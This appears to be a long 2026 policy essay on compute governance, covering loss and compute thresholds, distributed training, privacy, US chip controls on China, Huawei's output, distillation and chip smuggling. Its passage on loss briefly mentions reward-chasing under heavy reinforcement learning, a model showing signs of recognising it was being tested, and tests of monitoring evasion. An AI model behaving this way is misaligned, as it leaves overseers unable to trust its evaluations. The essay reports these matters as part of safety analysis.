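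Losses are hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's best released model has a loss of 0.237, but this doesn't show that it is far ahead of OpenAI, because the two companies test on different text and divide it into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Developers could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same text, if they agreed on a text that none of them had trained on.

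Kaplan's main objection is that loss, measured before reinforcement learning, misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

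Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to manipulate. A developer could change the last stage of pretraining so that the model predicted text slightly worse, then make up the difference later. Customers don't pay for better text prediction, so the developer would lose almost nothing. A limit might also push companies towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models misbehaved less than its smaller ones. Kaplan treats that result as preliminary, partly because the largest model showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested.

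Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that perplexity leaves out at least half the picture but finds it useful, especially for tracking one company's models over time. Kaplan's alternative is to keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

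Compute is useful to governments partly because a cloud company can check it from outside. Both proposals give up this advantage, because checking loss or test results requires access inside the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host independent evaluators, but a developer that wants to hide its work won't invite them.

### What a training threshold now catches

Reinforcement learning creates problems for compute thresholds as well. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration began roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The American and European laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but it is harder to count than pretraining compute because the model makes many attempts at each task, and the developer has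 to include the failed attempts and the work of grading them.

A company can also apply reinforcement learning to a model someone else published. Under the European one-third rule, a company that modified Llama 3.1 405B would generally take on a developer's duties only if it used more than about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. It could use 10^25 operations to make the model better at hacking and stay below that threshold, even though this is more than twice the total for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

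Longer inference adds capability that thresholds based on training compute do not measure. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 operations, while an answer that follows 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as many. The second answer may solve a problem that the first could not. If a developer tests a model only with short reasoning, users who pay for longer reasoning may find abilities that the tests missed.

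Using this kind of capability on a large scale also takes a lot of computing power. A million of the long answers would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, or about 14 hours on 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. Many would-be attackers can generate a few such answers, but a group that needs billions of them must own or rent many chips. Longer inference therefore makes training thresholds less useful and gives governments more reason to watch who rents chips.

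Spreading training across many sites can make a run harder to detect, but a run of 10^26 operations crosses the legal threshold wherever the chips are. The engineering difficulty is communication, because in ordinary training all the chips exchange their results after each step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the updates take up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and sending them over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 11 minutes. If each step of calculation takes ten seconds, the chips spend nearly all their time waiting.

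DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites in this example would work for 83 minutes and then wait for 11. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers spread over three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because most of the work consists of attempts at tasks, which the sites can make independently.

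A company can already combine several of its own large data centres, but those are visible to satellites. Training in secret would require many small sites, each below the size inspectors look for. A thousand sites with 16 H100s each would have the same peak speed as the 16,000-chip cluster, but their operator would still have to buy 16,000 chips, connect them and keep the project quiet. Distributed training therefore makes records of chip sales more important and inspections of large buildings less important.

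### Would a cap stop algorithms from improving?

If governments limited compute, researchers might find better methods on small clusters. Barnett tested this possibility in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 and estimates the compute needed to develop each one. About half would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or under a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which explains why Barnett's later proposal for an international halt would restrict some research as well as cap training.

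The count treats every innovation as equally important, and the half that needed more compute may have contributed most of the improvement. It also includes only ideas that succeeded. Many methods work well in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers with eight chips would have had trouble telling which of their ideas would work at larger scale. Barnett also found that the compute needed for the more demanding innovations had doubled each year. A strict cap would probably slow progress more than the figure of one half suggests, but it wouldn't stop it.

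Supporters of compute governance reply that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an "access effect", which lets more people reach a given capability, from a "performance effect", which lets everyone do more with the compute they have.

Suppose one developer has enough computing power for 10^26 operations and another has enough for 10^24. If methods become six times more efficient in a year, the two can then do what would previously have taken 6 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^24 operations. The larger developer still has a hundred times as much compute. At that rate, if neither buys more chips, the smaller one reaches the larger one's starting point after about 2.6 years. It takes longer if some methods work better at large scale or the larger developer keeps its discoveries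 secret, and less time if the smaller one trains on the larger one's outputs.

This reply is strong when the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, since access to more chips preserves a lead even while costs fall. It is much weaker when the aim is to keep a dangerous capability away from everyone. A model that can help design a virus is still dangerous if a better model exists elsewhere. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread. They want the largest developers, who will usually discover such capabilities first, to test for them and share what they learn, so that governments can prepare defences before the capabilities spread.

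### Privacy, secrecy and power

There would be reasons to worry about governments controlling compute even if it were a perfect guide to danger. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build and use the best models. Sastry and colleagues, who favour some compute governance, take this danger seriously. Officials who control access to chips can favour friends, punish critics or protect established companies from competition.

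Monitoring computing power can expose sensitive information even before anyone abuses it. A record of chip-hours can reveal that a company is training a large model, how big the run is and when it will probably finish, even though it doesn't contain the customer's files. This information is commercially sensitive because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to companies whose AI products compete with their own. A government register of clusters would also give spies a list of targets. OpenAI acknowledged this kind of drawback when it published its perplexity figures, which Pachocki wrote would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

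Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails:

- Leave out small-scale AI computing and computing that has nothing to do with AI.
- Use methods that protect privacy, such as reporting only totals.
- Keep compute controls for risks that justify acting in advance.
- Review regularly which chips and uses the controls cover.
- Give people affected by the controls procedural protections, such as consultation and a way to appeal.

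Of the five guardrails, the exemption for small-scale computing protects privacy the most. When the threshold is 10^26 operations, a government needs to know only about customers who use something like 28 million H100-hours at full speed, and very few do. But algorithmic progress weakens this protection. If the computing needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, an equivalent model needs about 780,000 chip-hours two years later. A government that lowered its threshold to match would have to watch far more universities and ordinary businesses. If it kept the old threshold, it would protect their privacy but miss more of the capable models. None of the guardrails removes this conflict, though regular reviews would at least force officials to decide whether they cared more about privacy or about catching those models.

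Procedural protections work only if governments adopt them, and the American record is poor. The Biden administration wrote the AI Diffusion Rule without formally consulting the industry, and the Trump administration's export licences for China became public only because a committee chairman released them. Both cases concern export controls, where secrecy is normal, but a government used to secrecy there might well make domestic rules the same way.

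Power would be concentrated even if governments did nothing, since five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute. Some kinds of compute governance, such as public clusters for researchers, reduce that concentration a little, while licences and caps are more likely to increase it. The objection about power is therefore strong against a system in which officials approve each large training run, but weak against a duty to report one.

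### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could answer much of the factual question with better records from developers. They calculate algorithmic progress from public estimates of training compute, which are missing for many models and were typically too high for Claude. If the estimates for recent models are too high, researchers have probably understated how fast methods are improving. Developers could publish each model's total training compute, with pretraining and reinforcement learning listed separately, next to its results on common tests.

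They could also run Davidson's comparison by training a model with this year's methods on last year's compute. If the model kept most of the improvement over last year's, a cap on compute would do little to slow progress. If performance dropped sharply, that would mean better algorithms depend on more compute, so limiting chips would also limit algorithmic progress.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI does and how well people oversee it. The compute figures would show whether experiments use far more compute than final training runs, and whether AI systems that do research are reducing or increasing the need for experiments.

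To test whether training compute is a guide to danger, evaluators could give the same hacking and biology tests to models released in the same month but trained with very different amounts of compute, allowing each model the same amount of reasoning. Hooker's objection would be much stronger if the models trained with less compute did as well as those trained with more. To find out how long a lead lasts, a team with about 3 × 10^24 operations could try to match a two-year-old model that took 10^26, using only published methods and no output from larger models. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, the team should just succeed.

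## Whether chip controls slow China and what they cost

Denying China chips gives the United States a lead only if China can't make enough chips itself and its AI developers can't manage without them. Even then, the controls might cost American companies and their allies more than they gain. The evidence is best on chip production, because satellite images, company accounts and dismantled chips reveal a lot about China's factories and data centres. The evidence is weaker on how far the shortage holds back Chinese AI models, because nobody can observe how they would have developed without the controls.

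### Chipmaking without EUV machines

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has no EUV lithography machines, so it prints its finest patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older machines. Its most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. That is half the density of the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of a 5nm process this decade.

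SMIC was already behind TSMC before the controls. It began volume production at 14nm in late 2019, about four years after TSMC reached a similar stage. Phones with processors made on SMIC's N+3 process went on sale in late 2025, more than five years after TSMC passed that level of transistor density. So the gap has grown since the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling China an EUV machine, but SMIC has continued to make denser chips.

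Density also doesn't measure how many of the chips work. SMIC doesn't publish its yields. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its latest AI chips was close to 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's phone processors, at 137 square millimetres each, work. By the yield formula given earlier, that implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, contains two processors of about 665 square millimetres each, and at that defect rate only 18% of processors that size would work. For the Ascend 950, Huawei cut the processors to about 400 square millimetres, which would raise the yield to 35%. It probably accepted smaller processors because it could make many more of them.

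China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine produced EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML delivered its first prototypes to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers started mass production with EUV 13 years later. China may be faster because it can learn from ASML's solutions, but making a few chips in 2030 would still be far from mass production.

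### Huawei's output and its shortage of memory

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that it will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The table gives the figures behind that estimate, from Epoch AI's full report.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
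| Total computing power, 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Operations per second on 4-bit numbers | 2 × 10^15 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 × 10^15 (B300) |
| Fastest memory on these chips (GB/s) | 4,000 | 8,000 |

Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 950 compares better on memory, which matters more for inference.

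High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output in 2026. About 750,000 of its chips this year use slower memory instead, which suits them to processing a user's input but not to generating long answers. Another 430,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and 80,000 on newly smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 contain Chinese HBM, nearly all of it from CXMT. Chinese companies bought some 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months before the American restriction of December 2024 took effect, enough for more than a million Ascend chips. That stockpile should run out this year, so the restriction is only now having its full effect.

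Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone. But analysts expect CXMT's HBM capacity to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. On optimistic assumptions, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is at least half of what Nvidia makes today, though Nvidia will probably be making several times more than Huawei by then. Controls that keep China far behind may therefore still leave it with a great deal of computing power, which matters if the worry is that it could develop a particular dangerous capability.

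Demand in China already exceeds what Huawei can make. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company postponed selling its AI chips abroad in September. David Sacks's fear that Huawei would use a protected home market to compete worldwide has not come true yet, mainly because the company has no chips to spare.

### China's data centres

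Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows the shortage more directly. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count and measure the site's cooling units, then estimated how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. They put the site's operating capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the world's largest. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

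China isn't short of buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put its total data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. China has more than two-fifths of the American data-centre capacity but only about a seventh of the AI compute delivered since 2022.

A site like Horinger is still big enough for frontier training. At 40% of peak speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks, and Jared Kaplan has disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations than that. Huawei's less mature software would slow the run, perhaps doubling its length. The shortage should limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve more than it limits the size of a single training run.

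### Running and training models on Chinese chips

Chinese chips can now serve a modern model to the public. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950, and said the system was handling substantial traffic. In a two-hour sample reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the typical wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then appeared at 138 tokens a second. Each chip earned 118 yuan (about $18) an hour at off-peak prices, according to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (连, 2026).

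Those are good speeds for long requests, but the chips had already processed most of the input tokens and could reuse the cached results. DeepSeek also didn't say how many Ascend chips it has or what share of its traffic they carry. The same software runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without failing. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. There has been some progress since. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of the smaller version, V4-Flash, according to Baptista of Reuters. Quartz (2026) notes that neither company disclosed how much. Tom's Hardware reports that a team led by Huawei later refined the larger version, which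 has 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Refining a finished model usually takes much less computing than training it from scratch.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, made the boldest claim when it said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. It is at least arithmetically possible. If the model uses 50 billion parameters for each token and learned from 30 trillion tokens, training would take 9 × 10^24 operations, which 50,000 chips as fast as the 910C could finish in about nine days at 30% of peak speed. Even if breakdowns made the run several times longer, it would be feasible. If Meituan's account is right, Chinese chips are already usable for large training runs, and China's main problem is that it has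 too few of them.

### How far behind Chinese models are

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have followed an average of seven months later, ranging from four to 14 months. In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. It used nine tests, including two with non-public questions that developers couldn't have trained on.

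Other reports suggest a much smaller gap. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's AI Index found in April 2026 that the best Chinese model scored only 2.7% below the best American one. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3%, a record low. Such percentages are hard to interpret. If one model scores 97% on an easy test and another scores 94%, the second makes twice as many mistakes and might do far worse on harder work.

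The latest results show that the measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. In early December the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. 祁瑞峰 (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the Kimi model fell from fourth in the world on the previous version of the index to twelfth on the new one, after Artificial Analysis added realistic software projects, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. 祁瑞峰 thinks the new version is fairer because it measures the long, difficult work that people now want from AI. If so, the older tests understated the American lead.

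Measuring the gap in months is also imprecise, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, because developers release models at intervals and a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose American models scored 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model, three months if measured from the July model, and six months if measured from April, when a line drawn through the American scores reaches 145. Differences of two or three months between published estimates may therefore mean very little.

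A lag of seven or eight months is about half what one would expect from the shortage of chips. By the calculation given earlier, a country with a seventh as much compute would reach each size of training run about 16 months late if compute were the only factor. Chinese developers have made up the difference somehow, whether through efficient methods, published research, smuggled or rented chips, or training on the output of American models.

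#### What DeepSeek's models reveal

DeepSeek's V3 model is a poor test of chip controls because the company trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. People who argue that the controls don't work usually cite DeepSeek. It trained V3, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it valued at $5.6 million, a figure that excludes the cost of research, failed experiments and staff.

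The later models show more signs of shortage. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than leading American ones because it was trained with less compute. The larger version of V4 cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's model and $25 for Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). But DeepSeek warned that it couldn't serve many users at once until the Ascend 950 arrived in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported. The price advantage also shrank in a fairer comparison by CAISI, which found that V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, depending on the test.

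Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, said that OpenAI put huge amounts of computing into research on its next models, while at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Some of this may be lobbying, but DeepSeek's warning about V4 put off paying customers, so the company had little reason to invent it.

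A Huawei executive said in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has an interest in saying so, and a year later it couldn't meet demand at home.

### How much distillation explains

Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A developer that is behind sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves a lot of trial and error, and it saves computing power because the stronger model's owner supplies the chips that generate the answers. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models to build competing products.

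On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Reuters reported in November that one American official called this the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

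The most detailed public numbers on distillation come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At a guess of 5,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 80 billion tokens, or about 0.5% of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Distillation on that scale can't replace the main phase of training, but it could be very valuable afterwards, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write software and work as an agent, because good examples of such work are scarce.

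DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of those exchanges, too few to explain much of its success. DeepSeek may also have used other American models, or accounts that Anthropic didn't find. The public evidence is consistent with distillation being one of several causes, but it doesn't establish the official's claim that distillation is the main one.

Distillation makes the effect of chip controls harder to judge. If Chinese models kept up partly by learning from the answers of American ones, the chip shortage hurt them more than their test scores suggested, and those scores might fall behind once American companies blocked distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months because of both the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. 祁瑞峰 adds that the gap may also come from American developers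 now using their best models to speed up their own research, an advantage that nobody can copy through distillation.

### What the controls cost American companies

The best study of the cost to suppliers, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), looks at an older part of American policy. In this Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva matched the government's lists of restricted Chinese companies with data on their suppliers. They then compared the American suppliers with similar companies that had no customers on the lists.

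The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% relative to what the wider market's movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. Many also stopped selling to other Chinese customers, including some that faced no restrictions. The study found no sign that they replaced this business at home or in allied countries.

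The comparison is fairly convincing evidence that the listings caused the losses. But the study covers many technologies, and most of the listings came before the boom in AI chips. Suppliers of ordinary electronics couldn't easily find new customers, whereas Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill.

When the US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. It sold no H20s in China that quarter, Geopolitechs reports, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion. Yet its total revenue from data-centre processors fell by only 1% from the previous quarter and was 50% higher than a year earlier. Jensen Huang said that October that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero. Until the shortage of chips ends, most of this loss is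 the risk that Chinese customers will not come back when Nvidia needs them.

Makers of chipmaking machines have fewer alternative buyers, because China has been one of their largest markets. Some have gained from gaps in the rules. The Dutch company Besi makes machines that bond chips directly on top of each other. The controls don't cover these machines, and Huawei needs them for its plan to stack processors. Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year, according to Epoch AI.

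### Rare earths and the affiliates rule

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over minerals. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and some chipmaking equipment. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned US-bound exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, three other metals used in electronics and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Ford had to stop production at its Chicago plant for a week because it ran out of magnets.

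A new American rule then led to a more serious confrontation. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the affiliates rule, which extended its Entity List restrictions to any business at least half owned by listed companies. Previously, a listed company could set up a subsidiary with a new name and keep buying until BIS listed that too. The rule closed this gap but affected thousands of ordinary businesses. It covered Nexperia, for example, because its Chinese owner was on the list. The American toolmaker Applied Materials expected the rule to reduce its sales by $600 million over the next year.

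Ten days later, China announced that it would require export licences for five more rare earths and for foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The rules singled out advanced chips, so in theory TSMC or Samsung might have needed Beijing's approval for some sales. China had copied the American foreign direct product rule. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026, and China suspended its October rules for a year.

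Both sides kept the truce in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension to 10 January 2027. On 9 November China extended its suspension of export bans on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It did the same for trade and investment bans on 11 American companies, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) linked that extension to trade talks held in September. Neither Chinese announcement covers the October rare-earth rules, whose suspension was due to end at about the same time.

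Not all of this resulted from chip controls, since China's April measures responded to tariffs. But the affiliates rule shows that retaliation can limit American policy, because the United States gave up a measure that its own officials thought necessary. Retaliation doesn't prevent all new controls, though. Ten days after extending the suspension, BIS removed the Diffusion Rule and restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses the change.

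### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of the controls requires an estimate of how many chips China would have bought without them. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and the other restricted countries had brought in 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If those countries had kept a fifth of Nvidia's sales, they would receive about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, five times Huawei's entire output. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. These figures suggest that the controls have deprived China of a great deal of computing power.

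The true loss is probably smaller than 4.6 million. American companies have increased their spending on AI much faster than Chinese ones, so China's share of Nvidia's sales would have shrunk anyway. According to Stanford's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Beijing might also have limited imports to protect Huawei, as it has done with the H200.

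Less compute doesn't necessarily mean worse models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year, and argued that the American advantage lay in the total number of chips, which determines how widely a country can use AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* likewise judges the controls by access to computing power, not by the state of China's chip industry. These are reasonable standards, but supporters of the controls who adopt them can't use test scores by themselves to judge whether the policy is working, whether the gap in scores is narrow or wide.

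The French company Mistral can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, yet its models have generally been weaker than the best Chinese ones. Talent, money and a large home market clearly matter as well as access to chips. But the comparison is rough, and China might still have done better with more chips, as its developers' complaints suggest.

Another reading is that the controls slow China now but speed up its chip industry, and so weaken the American position later. CXMT's rapid expansion fits this view. But China was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, and the controls deny them the machines they need most.

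The next year should provide better evidence, though the American measures came so close together that their effects will be hard to separate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how the United States and its AI companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once in November. The timing of the effects may help distinguish them. A developer that loses access to American models' answers should fall behind within a few months, when it refines its next model. A chip shortage should act more slowly, as American computing power grows faster than China's. If Chinese models fall further behind in early 2027 and the gap then holds steady, the loss of distillation was probably the larger cause.

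Comparing Chinese companies would also help. ByteDance has been able to rent many chips abroad, while Zhipu, which BIS put on the Entity List in January 2025, has had fewer options. If the companies with more chips consistently produce better models than rivals with similar staff and budgets, the shortage matters. A full account of a leading model trained only on Chinese chips, including the number of chips, the length of the run and the failures, would be strong evidence that the shortage matters less for training than the Americans hope. The rental price of an H100 in China is another good indicator because it should fall towards the American price as the shortage ends.

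Evidence on retaliation may come sooner. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Congress may have passed the chip measures in the defence bill by then. If China responds with new mineral controls while American tariffs stay the same, it will be much clearer how much of the harm from retaliation is due to the chip controls rather than the tariffs.

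## Whether chips can be tracked after sale or rental

Judging the controls requires knowing how many restricted chips Chinese companies use despite them. Some reach China through diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country not authorised to have them. Others stay abroad, and Chinese companies rent them over the internet. Diversion has been illegal all along, but this remote access was mostly legal until November 2026.

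### How many chips smugglers have moved

In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that Nvidia's largest systems weigh almost two tons. A month later Grunewald and Fist published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000, worth about $3.5 billion at $25,000 each. The range is wide because they had to infer the size of a hidden trade from the few parts that had been discovered.

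Court cases provide firmer numbers but cover only the schemes that investigators found. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia, and a minister later put the servers' value at about $390 million. That December the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner over a scheme to export H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, which would be about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each.

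A much larger case began in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors believe many of them went to China. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, the whole purchase would contain about 50,000 chips. The charges are still allegations. In most of these cases, an intermediary in a country with easier access to chips allegedly bought them and gave false information about the final customer.

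The Singapore company Megaspeed has drawn the most attention. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no reason to believe the company had diverted chips.

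Megaspeed was probably acting legally at the time if it kept its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, but not if it sent them to China without a licence. Selling chips to Megaspeed at all would have required a licence if its ultimate parent was Chinese. Sales records can't settle the case, so an investigator has to find out where the chips are, who uses them and who owns the company.

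#### The 1.5-gigawatt estimate

The largest recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's other power use, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, and another year of smuggling could explain much of the difference.

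The public evidence for the SemiAnalysis figure comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it. If a Malaysian company buys a Taiwanese server and sends it on to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The server imports China reports from Taiwan are worth 75 times the server exports Taiwan reports to China.

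Nanos and colleagues accept that import and export figures never match exactly, and that the customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. They use price to tell AI servers from ordinary ones. In the Indonesian and Malaysian figures, the average server is worth $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical for a server with eight leading AI chips and far too much for an ordinary one. They estimate that public statistics show at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026.

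The prices are good evidence that AI servers reach China this way, but they don't by themselves support a figure as high as 1.5 gigawatts. $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, and their 220,000 chips would need about 0.3 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years, on private data that outsiders can't check, and on chips re-exported from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source. Customs figures don't show which chips a server contains, so some of the trade may have been legal.

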